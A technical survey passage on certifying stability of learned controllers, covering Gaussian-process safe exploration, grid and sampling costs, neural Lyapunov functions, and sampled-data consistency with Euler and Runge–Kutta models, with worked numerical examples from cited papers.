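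During exploration, better data enlarge the safe set, which in turn allows better data to be collected, until neither improves. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this end point as an equilibrium between the largest safe region and the least uncertain model. It cites the 2017 algorithm as a representative example of safe exploration but notes that such methods have no theory of the best model accuracy they can reach.

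### The pendulum experiments

The 2017 experiment was run in simulation. Its prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. A policy designed for that model pushed too weakly and stabilised the simulated pendulum only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial safe set and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had not fallen.

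The 2016 experiment, which kept the policy fixed, shows why relying on the prior model alone is dangerous. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long, and its motor can just balance gravity at 30°. The prior model has a mass of 0.1 kg and replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which raises that limit to 43°. A designer who trusted it would expect to recover from angles at which the real pendulum falls. The level set computed from the prior model contained unsafe states. The level set certified after 100 measurements contained none, but it was smaller than the true safe set. Part of this gap comes from the grid margin rather than from learning, because the level set in the 2016 notebook is too small even when it is computed from the true dynamics.

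The choice of V also limits how much of the region of attraction can be certified. The level sets of a quadratic V are ellipses, but the true region usually has a different shape. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained V as a network with three layers of 64 units, built so that V is positive away from the target. They applied the same grid test to a simulated pendulum with a fixed linear policy. Their V certified more of the true region than a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial did. The polynomial did badly because the method that finds it cannot represent the limit on the motor's torque. During training, the decrease condition tended to fail near the target, where the learned V became flat. To address this, they penalised violations heavily and divided each one by V, so that states near the target counted for more.

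### How the grid grows with the number of state variables

Berkenkamp and colleagues measure the distance between two states by adding up the absolute differences in each variable. The centre of a square cell of width w is then w away from its corners, and in d dimensions the distance is dw/2. Keeping this distance at τ requires cells of width 2τ/d, which become narrower as d grows. A domain of width 2 along each axis therefore needs d/τ cells per axis. The table gives the total number of cells for τ = 0.01.

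| State variables | Cells per axis | Cells in total | Storage for one number per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | under 1 kB |
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 | 0.3 MB |
| 3 | 300 | 27 million | 0.2 GB |
| 4 | 400 | 25.6 billion | 205 GB |
| 6 | 600 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 370 million GB |

Putting the pendulum on a moving cart raises the number of state variables from two to four. At a microsecond per prediction, one pass over the grid would then take about seven hours instead of 0.04 seconds, and the algorithm needs a pass after every update. A second reviewer of the 2017 paper complained that it dismissed this problem by saying that the policy can always be computed offline, even though the running time could be exponential in the number of dimensions.

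A uniform grid wastes most of its points, since only the states where V barely falls need a fine one. A notebook in *safe learning* starts from a coarse grid and refines it where necessary. If the state at the centre of a cell fails with the margin L_Δ τ but would pass with L_Δ τ/N, the program splits the cell and checks N^d new points with the smaller margin. The notebook uses 501 points per axis, or about 250,000 in total, while its uniform alternative uses 3,001 per axis, or nine million. At the maximum N of 16, splitting a cell adds 256 points in two dimensions but 65,536 in four, so refinement makes the check practical for only one or two more dimensions.

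Random sampling does not remove the exponential dependence on dimension either. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses sampled states to bound the violation of a decrease condition over a whole region. The bound has a statistical part, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and a geometric part, which is the Lipschitz constant times the radius r of the balls needed to cover the region. Covering the region takes at most (2D/r)^d balls, where D is the region's diameter and d is its dimension. Halving r multiplies that limit by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four.

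Some recent work still uses a coarse grid. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), which computes sets of states from which a plant can stay safe, uses a grid of 41 × 41 states, spaced 0.2 apart, and 9 possible inputs. Its Lipschitz constant of 2.42 is the largest slope found at the grid points, which the paper describes as an estimate and not a certified bound. The function could be steeper between grid points, where the constant has to be valid. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists two practical bottlenecks of this approach: the conservatism of Lipschitz bounds and grids, and the need for an initial safe policy or set.

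### Replacing the fixed multiplier

Both pendulum experiments set the multiplier to 2 instead of using the theoretical β_n. If the Gaussian process describes the plant correctly, the error bound then holds at any one state with a probability of about 95 per cent. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee applies to each state separately, not jointly to the whole level set. V has to fall at every state, so a single state where the error bound fails can invalidate the proof. The simulations were safe, but they do not establish that the guarantee holds with the theorem's probability of 1 − δ.

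The shortcut is used because the theoretical intervals are very wide. With B = 1, δ = 0.05, n = 50 and γ_n as low as 1, the 2016 formula gives a multiplier of about 314. This would make the intervals more than 150 times as wide as the shortcut's, and hardly any states would pass the test.

A joint guarantee needs a much smaller multiplier if the designer assumes that the plant's unknown part really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Dividing a failure probability of 5 per cent equally among 40,000 grid states leaves about one in a million for each, which corresponds to a multiplier of 4.85 if each prediction has one uncertain component. For 25.6 billion states, the multiplier would be 7.04. These values cover a single round of checking, and 50 rounds on the smaller grid would need about 5.6. A joint guarantee was therefore possible for the pendulum, but with error bounds nearly three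 times as wide. Dividing the probability equally makes the bounds wider than necessary, because errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* instead computes its multipliers from 1,000 functions drawn from the process.

A real pendulum, however, has one fixed set of dynamics rather than a random draw, and the guarantee for a fixed function needs the norm bound B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) considers it mostly harmless to assume that the norm is finite, but a severe limitation to assume that a bound on it is known. It concludes that algorithms whose safety depends on such a bound cannot at present be guaranteed safe in practice. The paper is about methods that tune controllers by safe trial and error, but its argument applies equally to the theoretical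 β_n here. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from how fast the approximation error falls as data accumulate, instead of guessing it. However, a finite set of samples cannot rule out a sharp feature between them.

Other successors keep the assumption on the norm and tighten the rest of the bound. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that holds with certainty when the noise never exceeds a known limit. It has the same structure as a Gaussian-process confidence bound and covers functions with several outputs, such as the next state of a plant. Using it in U_n would remove δ from the stability theorem.

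*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares its own bound with two older ones in a safe-control task with up to 1,000 data points and δ = 0.001. A bound published by Abbasi-Yadkori in 2013 gave the lowest success rate. The other, by Fiedler and colleagues, has a multiplier β that grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. Repeated measurements at one state reduce σ only in proportion to one over the same square root, so βσ stops shrinking and further data no longer help the test to pass.

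Two papers replace the interval with a collection of possible plants. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws a finite number of functions from the Gaussian process and predicts the motion under each. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires its safety constraints to hold for every sampled plant. The real plant then satisfies them too if at least one sample is close enough to it. The paper derives how many samples make such a close match likely, and notes that the number can be large.

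Computing time is another obstacle, since exact prediction with n measurements involves an n × n matrix. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the process with a fixed number of trigonometric functions. Its error bound resembles the usual one but has extra terms for the part of the plant that these functions cannot represent, which more data do not reduce. Unless that part is zero at the target, it acts like the constant ε of the one-dimensional example and limits the proof to practical stability.

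*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) brings back the sampling term that the 2017 inequality does not need. It learns a correction to a linear model, assumes that V falls by at least λV per step on that linear model, and allows for an error of up to ηh² in the change of V over a sampling period h. Even if the learned correction were zero and had no error, V would be guaranteed to fall only where it exceeds ηh²/λ. Because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to h, halving the sampling period roughly halves this threshold rather than quartering it.

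## Neural controllers for plants known only from data: bounding the model error from samples

An ordinary neural network, unlike a Gaussian process, gives no uncertainty with its predictions, so a designer who models the plant with one must bound the model error another way. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) derives the bound from the network's errors on known samples and from limits on how fast the plant and the network can change between samples. One network learns the dynamics, and a second, with six hidden neurons, represents the Lyapunov function V and is trained together with the controller. An automated solver then searches for states that violate the decrease condition. Any it finds are added to the training data, and training resumes.

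### A margin on the rate of change

The method works in continuous time, so in this section f gives the plant's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), rather than its next state. V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), which is the slope of V along each coordinate times the plant's speed along that coordinate, summed over all coordinates. V falls wherever this rate is negative. For the plant dx/dt = −2x and V = x², the rate is 2x · (−2x) = −4x².

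The designer can compute this rate only for the learned model φ, and so requires V to change on the model at a rate below −β rather than just below zero. Here β is a fixed positive number, unrelated to the multiplier β_n of the Gaussian process. Let M be the largest slope of V. If φ predicts the state's rate of change with an error of at most e, the rates of V on the plant and on the model differ by at most M·e, so V falls on the plant whenever M·e is below β.

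This is the term L_V ε from the general inequality, with M in place of L_V and with the error and the decrease measured per second instead of per step. There is no sampling term because the theorem assumes continuous feedback, and no grid term because the solver checks every state in the region except those in a small ball around the target.

The proof holds for errors in the plant's rate of change up to β/M. Doubling V doubles both β and M, so it leaves this limit unchanged.

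### From the samples to every state

For any state and input (x, u), let (y, v) be the nearest sample, which is at most a distance δ away. (In the previous section, δ was a failure probability.) We get from the plant to the model in three steps.

1. Between (x, u) and (y, v), the plant's rate of change varies by at most K_f δ, where K_f is the plant's Lipschitz constant.
2. At the sample, the plant and the model differ by at most α, the worst error on any sample.
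3. Between (y, v) and (x, u), the model varies by at most K_φ δ, where K_φ is the model's Lipschitz constant.

Together they give the condition

‖f(x, u) − φ(x, u)‖ ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ < β/M.

Here δ is the spacing between data samples, whereas the grid spacing τ was the spacing between the states at which V is checked. The samples used to measure α need not be training data. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on one set and then measured α on a much larger one, which made δ smaller.

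They report all the constants for two simulated plants. The first is a unicycle, a wheeled robot that has to follow a circle of radius 1. Its state is its distance from the circle and its heading error, and its input is the turning rate. The second is an inverted pendulum. The last three rows of the table follow from the others.

| Quantity | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Plant constant K_f | below 45 | below 33.214 |
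| Model constant K_φ | 108 | 633.8 |
| Distance δ to the nearest sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Worst sample error α | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Largest slope M of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Margin β | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Bound on the model error | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| Bound multiplied by M | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| Samples on a cubic grid | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |

For the unicycle, (45 + 108) × 0.0001 is 0.0153. Adding α gives 0.0223, and multiplying by 4.43 gives 0.0988. The check passes by about one per cent for the unicycle and about two per cent for the pendulum.

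Because the remaining margin is so small, the guaranteed convergence is slow. V is the output of a tanh function, so it never exceeds 1. On the model, V falls by at least 0.1 per second, so the state must reach the excluded ball within ten seconds. On the plant, the proof guarantees a fall of only 0.0012 per second, so reaching the ball could take almost 14 minutes.

These experiments also leave almost no margin for measurement noise. Their samples are exact. An extra error of 0.0003 in the measured rate of change, far below the 0.1 of the earlier sensor example, would make the unicycle fail. The paper lists noisy measurements among its limitations.

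### How many samples a small distance needs

In two dimensions, the centre of a square grid cell is 0.71 cell widths from the nearest sample. Keeping that distance, δ, at 0.0001 on a square of side 3 takes 450 million samples. The paper gives only one sample count, 9 million on this square, for a third plant, an oscillator with two state variables and no input. On a regular grid, 9 million samples would give δ = 0.0007. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs at random, which leaves a largest gap with a radius of about 0.0024.

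The unicycle needs samples in three dimensions, because the model has to be accurate for every input the controller might choose as well as for every state. The states lie within 0.8 of the target and the inputs between −5 and 5. A cubic grid with δ = 0.0001 then has 13 trillion points. Any arrangement needs at least 4.8 trillion, because each sample covers only a ball of radius δ. A fast computer can evaluate a known formula 13 trillion times, but a real robot that delivered a thousand measurements per second would need about 400 years to sample this grid.

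With 9 million samples on a grid, δ for the unicycle would be 0.011 and β would have to exceed 7.7. Since V is at most 1, the robot would have to reach the excluded ball within 0.13 seconds from anywhere in the region. At a speed of 1 it travels only 0.13 in that time, so no controller could meet this condition.

Two changes would reduce the number of samples considerably. The first is to sample only the inputs that the final controller chooses, because the proof uses the error bound only there. The pairs (x, π(x)) form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of states and inputs. For the published unicycle controller, about 800 million samples would cover this surface at the same δ, though any later change to the controller would require new ones.

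Second, a smoother model would reduce the number of samples needed. For the pendulum, K_φ is 19 times K_f and accounts for more than four fifths of the error bound. Zhou and colleagues prove that there is an accurate network with almost the same Lipschitz constant as the plant, but ordinary training did not produce one. If K_φ were near 33, δ could be ten times larger, and a thousandth of the samples would be enough.

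### The plant's Lipschitz constant

Like the norm bound for a Gaussian process, K_f cannot be determined from samples alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume the designer knows K_f, and in their experiments they compute it from the plant's true equations.

The pendulum's K_f can be calculated from its physical parameters. With a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.1, the angular acceleration changes by at most 19.6 per radian of angle, 2.67 per unit of angular velocity and 26.7 per unit of torque. The square root of the sum of their squares is 33.214, which matches the published value. Someone who did not know the mass would have to allow for the lightest plausible pendulum, because it reacts most strongly to torque. If the mass could be as low as 0.08 kg, K_f would be 54. The check fails above 50.5, so the same data and controller would no longer be enough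 to prove stability.

If K_f and δ are correct, the error bound holds with certainty. If the samples are drawn randomly, δ is random, so the designer must either measure the largest gap or accept some probability that it is larger than assumed.

### The excluded ball and the linear controller

Like any constant margin, a fixed β fails close to the target. Zhou and colleagues therefore exclude a ball around the target from the solver's search, with a size parameter of 0.1 for the unicycle and 0.4 for the pendulum. Their stability theorem uses this parameter as the ball's radius, but the formula for the solver compares it with the squared distance, which would make the radii 0.32 and 0.63.

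Inside the ball, the proof relies on a linear controller. It assumes that the designer knows the plant's linear approximation at the target, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and that some linear feedback stabilises it. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design method, then provides such a feedback and a quadratic Lyapunov function. The proof also assumes that this function's region of attraction contains the ball and a level set of V around the ball. The learned V shows that the plant reaches the ball, and the quadratic function shows that it then converges to the target. Together they establish asymptotic stability, but the part of the guarantee nearest the target is assumed, as is the initial safe set of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

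Training starts from the LQR gains and then changes them, so the designer has to either switch to the linear controller inside the ball or check the trained one there. That check is simple when A and B are known. For the published pendulum controller, the eigenvalues of the linearised loop are about −4.4 and −2,800. Both are negative, so the upright position is stable under continuous feedback. However, the second eigenvalue is so large in magnitude that a zero-order hold longer than about 0.7 milliseconds would make the upright position unstable, and the continuous-time proof does not account for the hold.

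The unicycle controller has a small error inside the ball. To stay on the circle, the robot must keep turning even when its distance and heading errors are zero, and a constant inside the controller's tanh function sets that turning rate. The printed constant is 0.1974, which gives a rate of 0.974. At a speed of 1, the robot needs a rate of 1, which requires a constant of 0.2027. The printed value is the arctangent of 0.2, but it should be the inverse tanh of 0.2. The robot would settle about 0.0009 away from the circle. That hardly matters in practice, but it means the target is not an equilibrium, and the solver cannot detect this because it does not check points inside the ball.

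### Error bounds that come from outside

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, leave the estimation of the model error to someone else. Their method takes a model f and a bound ε(x) on the error in its rate of change, which may vary with the state. It then requires

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

at every state outside a ball of radius μ, where ω is positive away from the target. (If the error can act only in certain directions, only the slope of V in those directions counts.)

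The slope and the error here are local, whereas Zhou and colleagues multiply the largest slope by the largest error. For the model dx/dt = −2x with V = x² on |x| ≤ 1 and an error of at most 0.1, the largest slope is 2, so the margin is 0.2 and V provably falls only for |x| above 0.22. With the local slope, 2|x|, V provably falls for |x| above 0.05, the same limit as for V = |x| in the one-dimensional example.

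V and the controller are Lipschitz networks, whose layer weights are normalised to keep each network's Lipschitz constant within a limit chosen in advance. This makes verification faster but does not limit the slope of the plant, so K_f must still be found.

Wei and colleagues describe their guarantee as "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself" and state that they do not certify stability for an unknown model. The guarantee is deterministic if ε(x) is a hard limit, and holds with high probability if ε(x) comes from, say, a Gaussian process. They also show how to obtain a bound proportional to ‖x‖. If the model is exact at the target and the designer knows Lipschitz constants K_x and K_u for the difference between plant and model, the error is at most (K_x + K_u L_π)‖x‖. An accurate model can make these constants much smaller than K_f + K_φ, but finite samples again do not contain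 enough information to determine them.

The theorem establishes practical stability with a fixed remainder. After entering the ball of radius μ, the plant can leave it, but it cannot leave the smallest level set that contains the ball. If V = x₁² + 4x₂² and μ = 0.3, that level set extends to a distance of 0.6 from the origin. With no error and μ = 0, the theorem gives asymptotic stability.

In one simulation, an inverted pendulum is subject to friction and a periodic torque of up to 0.1, both of which the model omits. The certified set covers 72 to 75 per cent of the region studied, compared with 23 per cent for an LQR controller and 29 per cent for the earlier neural method that Zhou and colleagues extended. The simulation's designers chose the disturbance, so they knew ε(x) exactly. The experiment shows how much error the method can tolerate, but not how to bound the error for a real pendulum.

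### Covering a region with random samples

Sample coverage can also support a direct argument about the decrease condition. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, make this argument for observers, programs that estimate unmeasured states and disturbances. Here V is a quadratic function of the estimation error, and an observer is stable if this error shrinks.

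Training pushes a quantity F below a fixed negative value −ξ at each sampled error. F is an upper bound on the rate of change of V plus a required decay, and V falls fast enough wherever F is at most zero. Since the network is Lipschitz, F stays non-positive within some radius r of the sample. That radius is the positive solution of

C₂r² + C₁r + F = 0,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, on V and on an assumed limit on how fast the disturbance changes. With C₁ = 20 and C₂ = 10, a sample with F = −0.1 certifies a radius of 0.005, and one with F = −1 certifies 0.049.

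A region is safe if the certified balls cover it. Let r be the smallest certified radius, let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 that cover the region, and let q be the smallest probability that a random sample lands in any one of them. If each small ball contains a sample, every point of the region is within r of one. After T samples this has happened with probability at least

1 − N(1 − q)^T.

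For uniform sampling on a square of side 2 with r = 0.01, N is about 80,000, and reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.1 million samples. In four dimensions, the same confidence takes 690 billion samples. The confidence level applies only to whether the samples cover the domain, since the error bound within distance r of each sample is deterministic.

The theorem counts only successful samples, where training has achieved F ≤ −ξ, and assumes that they can occur anywhere in the region. They cannot occur close to zero error, because F is zero at zero error. If the disturbance keeps changing, F is positive nearby, because the disturbance term shrinks in proportion to the error while the other terms shrink with its square. The coverage argument therefore has to leave out a neighbourhood of the target, as a fixed β does.

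Wang and colleagues use the sampled condition only in the first phase of training. The final certificate is a matrix inequality on the network's weights, which covers all estimation errors at once. On a model of the X-29 aircraft, training with the matrix inequality alone took 2,210 seconds, and starting with the sampled phase reduced this to 895 seconds. The sampled phase alone took 100 seconds, but its typical estimation error was 1.03 metres, compared with 0.22 metres for the combined method.

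### A violation bound without an explicit model

*Koopman--Lyapunov and Koopman--Riccati Controller Synthesis* uses the Koopman operator instead of a fitted formula for f. This operator describes how functions of the state change as the plant moves. It is linear even if the plant is not, so methods for linear systems apply. The data enter through a descent condition, which the paper imposes only at the sampled states.

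If the samples are spaced in proportion to |x|, as described for the one-dimensional plant, the decrease condition can fail between them by at most c·r^p·|x|², where r is the ratio of the spacing to |x|. The exponent p is 1 for very smooth plants and lower for others. In five dimensions, halving this bound takes 32 times as many samples at p = 1, because r must be halved, and about a thousand times as many at p = 1/2, because r must be divided by four.

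This bound comes from the smoothness of the plant and the density of the samples. It is deterministic for a known sampling pattern. For uniformly random samples, the paper bounds the largest gap with high probability, and the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. The paper gives no numerical value for c, so a designer knows that some density is enough but cannot calculate whether a particular dataset has reached it.

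The method introduces a second error by replacing the instantaneous rate of change with a weighted average over short stretches of motion. The bound on this error is inversely proportional to the cube root of a tuning parameter, so halving the bound requires making the parameter eight times larger.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the operator of the controlled plant decays exponentially, and the paper acknowledges that passing the data test does not ensure this. This assumption is strong because the size of a state's representation in the paper's function space is proportional to the state's distance from the target, so exponential decay of the operator already implies that the plant converges. The data test adds an estimate of how fast V falls, but convergence depends on the assumption. Enforcing that decay with finite data remains an open problem.

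## Controllers designed on an Euler model: how small the sampling period must be

The stability proof of Zhou and colleagues assumes continuous feedback, without a zero-order hold. One remedy is emulation, designing the controller in continuous time and then running it with a short enough sampling period h. The other is to design the controller on an approximate sampled model, usually the Euler model, so that the design can account for h. On the one-dimensional plant, shortening the period was enough to correct a misleading Euler check. But no period is short enough for some controllers, and Nešić and colleagues found conditions that exclude these controllers.

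### One-step consistency and the factors of h

Let F(x) be the plant's true state one period after x, and let E(x) be the approximate model's prediction of that state, both with the controller in the loop. The designer may use a different policy and a different V for each h, provided that every V lies between the same two functions of ‖x‖, which are zero only at the target. The theorem requires three conditions to hold for all sufficiently small h.

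- One-step consistency: on any bounded region, ‖F(x) − E(x)‖ ≤ hρ(h), where ρ(h) goes to zero with h.
- Uniform decrease: V(E(x)) − V(x) ≤ −hα(‖x‖), where α is positive away from the target and does not depend on h.
- Uniform Lipschitz constant: on any bounded region that keeps a distance from the target, one constant L_V is valid for all h.

The controller then practically stabilises the real plant, from any bounded set of starting states if h is small enough.

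The proof uses the same substitution as the general inequality. Replacing E(x) with F(x) changes V by at most L_V hρ(h), so

V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −h [α(‖x‖) − L_V ρ(h)].

The common factor h cancels, so V decreases wherever α(‖x‖) exceeds L_V ρ(h). This inequality fails close to the target, where α is small, but the region where it fails shrinks with h. For the one-dimensional plant with policy u = −3x and V = |x|, α is 2|x| and ρ(h) is roughly h on |x| ≤ 1. The proof therefore fails within a radius of about h/2 (0.052 at h = 0.1, as before, and 0.005 at h = 0.01).

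The modelled decrease is about α(‖x‖) per second at any h, and the error is ρ(h) per second. An error of ch per step, for some constant c, would amount to c per second however small h is, so the error per step must shrink faster than h.

Euler's error shrinks like h², as on the one-dimensional plant, as long as the plant's speed stays bounded. If that speed is at most C and the plant's rate of change has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state, the error is at most LCh²/2. But C depends on the inputs, so if the controller applies larger inputs as h shrinks, C grows and the error may no longer scale as h².

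### Controllers that fail at every sampling period

Nešić and Teel illustrate this with a triple integrator, a plant whose state consists of position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration x₃, and whose input u is the rate of change of the acceleration. The controller is

u = −x₁/h³ − 3x₂/h² − 3x₃/h.

The controller brings the Euler model to rest at the target in three steps from any state. Starting at rest at position 1 with h = 0.1, it applies inputs of −1,000, 2,000 and −1,000 to the model. On the exact sampled model, the same controller gives a position of 0.54, a velocity of −17 and an acceleration of −678 after three steps. The closed loop with the exact model has an eigenvalue near −2.64, so the state eventually changes sign and grows by a factor of about 2.64 at every step.

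A shorter period does not help, because the eigenvalue is the same at every h. If time is measured in sampling periods instead of seconds, h disappears from the loop's equations, so sampling ten times faster makes the plant diverge ten times sooner.

One-step consistency fails. The Euler model leaves out the term h³u/6 in the next position. For bounded inputs that term is tiny when h is small, but here h³u contains −x₁, so the position error contains −x₁/6 however small h is. The velocity error contains −x₁/(2h), which grows as h shrinks. Nešić and Teel blame both the unbounded inputs and the overshoot. On the way to rest from position 1, the Euler model reaches an acceleration of 1/h², so no V can both lie between two fixed functions and decrease at every step for all h.

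A double integrator example from the paper by Nešić and colleagues shows that narrowly missing the consistency condition can be enough to prevent convergence. The input now sets the acceleration, and the controller is u = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/h. On the Euler model the state is multiplied by 1 − h every two steps, and some V meets both the decrease and the Lipschitz conditions. The one-step error, h|x₁ + 2x₂|/2, is proportional to h, so consistency just fails. If the real plant starts at position 0 with velocity 1, its velocity at the sampling instants alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

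Uniform decrease can also fail while the other conditions hold. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, Nešić and Teel consider a model that treats the input exactly and approximates only the term x. Their controller multiplies the model's state by 1 − h²/2 at every step. The model's error is also about h²/2, so it cancels the whole decrease. An error of that size would be harmless if V fell in proportion to h. On the plant, the state is multiplied by e^h − h − h²/2, which is above 1 for every positive h. At h = 0.1 this factor is 1.00017, compared with 0.995 on the model. The state takes almost seven minutes to double, so the instability could easily go unnoticed in a short simulation.

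Their last counterexample has no continuous V. The plant is dx/dt = u with a fixed sampling period, and the model slightly overestimates that period. At each step, the controller moves the model's state to the next integer towards zero, so 1.5 goes to 1 and then to 0. The real plant falls slightly short and lands just above 1, so the controller steers it towards 1 again at every later step, and it never gets past 1. A smaller overestimate brings the plant closer to 1 but still not past it. V cannot be continuous because the model jumps to 1 from states arbitrarily close to it, and V would have to drop by a fixed amount on every such jump, however short.

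### An optimisation-based controller at h = 0.2

The simulation by Taylor and colleagues, in which a continuous-time design fails at h = 0.2 and a sampled-data design succeeds, has controllers that are not learned. Each one solves a small optimisation problem at every sampling instant. The plant is an inverted pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂, where dx₂/dt = 10 sin x₁ + u, plus a third variable that settles by itself once the angle does. Both designs start from the law

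u = −10 sin x₁ − x₁/2 − (√3/2)x₂,

which cancels gravity and makes the pendulum behave like a damped spring. The corresponding Lyapunov function is V = √3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂². Under continuous feedback it falls at a rate of exactly x₁² + x₂².

The continuous-time design picks the smallest input for which V falls at least that fast at the instant of sampling. For this plant, that input is always either the spring law's input or zero, and holding a zero input for a whole period can make V rise sharply. Suppose x₁ = 0.74 and x₂ = −0.52, so the pendulum is swinging back towards upright. Without any input, V falls at 2.96 per second, well above the required 0.82, so the controller applies zero input. Gravity then reverses the motion. By the end of the period, the velocity is +0.82 and V has risen from 0.65 to 3.4.

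The sampled-data design instead requires V on the Euler model to fall by at least ch(x₁² + x₂²) by the end of the period, with c = 0.5. At the same state, the Euler model predicts that V would rise to 2.9 with no input, so the controller cannot leave the input at zero and applies about −4.8. With this input, V falls to 0.57 on the Euler model and 0.59 on the real plant.

Taylor and colleagues also derive a limit on h below which this optimisation problem always has a solution. Write A for the matrix of the damped spring and P for the matrix of V. Under the spring law, an Euler step changes V by −h‖x‖² + h²xᵀAᵀPAx, where x = (x₁, x₂). The largest eigenvalue of AᵀPA is 1.366, so V falls by at least half of h‖x‖² whenever

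h ≤ (1 − 0.5)/1.366 ≈ 0.37.

This limit applies to the Euler model, and not necessarily to the real plant. Near the upright position, the exact sampled model under the spring law is stable only for h below about 0.17. At h = 0.2 the Euler model predicts that the state shrinks by 8 per cent per step, but it actually grows by 1.6 per cent, so the spring law fails to stabilise the plant. The optimising controller did stabilise it in the simulation, but the theorem behind it guarantees only that some sufficiently small h will work, and does not give 0.37 as that value.

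### Runge–Kutta models

A better approximation of the next state makes such mistakes less likely. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the rate of change at several points within the period, with the input held constant. The midpoint method, for example, takes half an Euler step, then uses the rate of change at that point for the whole step. The table shows three methods applied to the one-dimensional plant, where the state after one period is a multiple of the state before it.

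| Model | Factor at h = 0.8 | Error at h = 0.8 | Error at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | −0.60 | 0.85 | 0.010 |
| Midpoint | −1.24 | 0.21 | 0.00034 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | −1.445 | 0.006 | 0.0000002 |
| Exact | −1.451 | – | – |

Either of the higher-order models would have exposed the unstable loop at h = 0.8.

*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2022) proves that every explicit Runge–Kutta model is one-step consistent if the dynamics are Lipschitz and the inputs stay bounded. The theorem does not guarantee the much smaller errors in the table, which also require the dynamics to be smooth. A neural network model with ReLU units has kinks, and the error can rise to order h² in a step that crosses one.

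In the same paper, a controller sometimes needs a higher-order model to work at all. The example is a controller that must keep a pendulum's angle within limits. Torque changes the velocity first, so an Euler step predicts the next angle from the current angle and velocity alone, and a condition on that prediction doesn't restrict the torque. The midpoint method includes the torque's effect on the angle within the same period, so the controller can use the predicted angle to choose a torque.

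Designing on a better model can also enlarge the region of attraction. Nešić and colleagues tested three controllers on the plant dx/dt = x³ + u. One cancels the cubic term in an Euler model, another cancels it in a second-order model, and the third is an emulated continuous-time law. The table gives the largest initial |x| from which the simulated plant converged.

| Sampling period h | Emulated law | Designed on Euler model | Designed on second-order model |
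|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 19.1 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The comparison partly reflects the choice of continuous-time law, which applies a larger input than the Euler design at large |x| and so overshoots more during a hold. In another example, from Nešić and Teel, a controller designed on the Euler model had a region of attraction at least four times as large as that of its continuous-time counterpart at every sampling period tested. For small h, the Euler-based controller in that example differs from the continuous-time law only by a correction proportional to h.

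If the hardware fixes h, the designer can refine the model by splitting each period into shorter Euler steps. For the one-dimensional plant at h = 0.8, three steps give a factor of −1.06, which reveals the instability. Nešić and Teel extend the theorem to this case, where the integration step goes to zero instead of h. The region of attraction may then stay bounded no matter how small the integration step is, because a plant such as dx/dt = x³ + u can reach infinity within one period if it starts far enough from the origin.

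### When sampling leaves no remainder

The remainder in the theorem of Nešić and colleagues comes from using the same error bound hρ(h) at every state. *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems* (Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich, 2021) starts from a sharper bound, in which the Euler model's error is at most a constant times h² times the plant's speed at the start of the period. If the controller's input keeps the plant at rest at the target, that speed is zero there, and if the closed loop is also Lipschitz, the error is at most hρ(h)‖x‖.

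With this proportional bound, the paper proves that the real loop converges exponentially, with no remainder, if the approximate loop does and h is small enough. The result covers every explicit Runge–Kutta model, and the sampling periods may vary as long as they stay below a limit that depends on how far from the target the plant may start.

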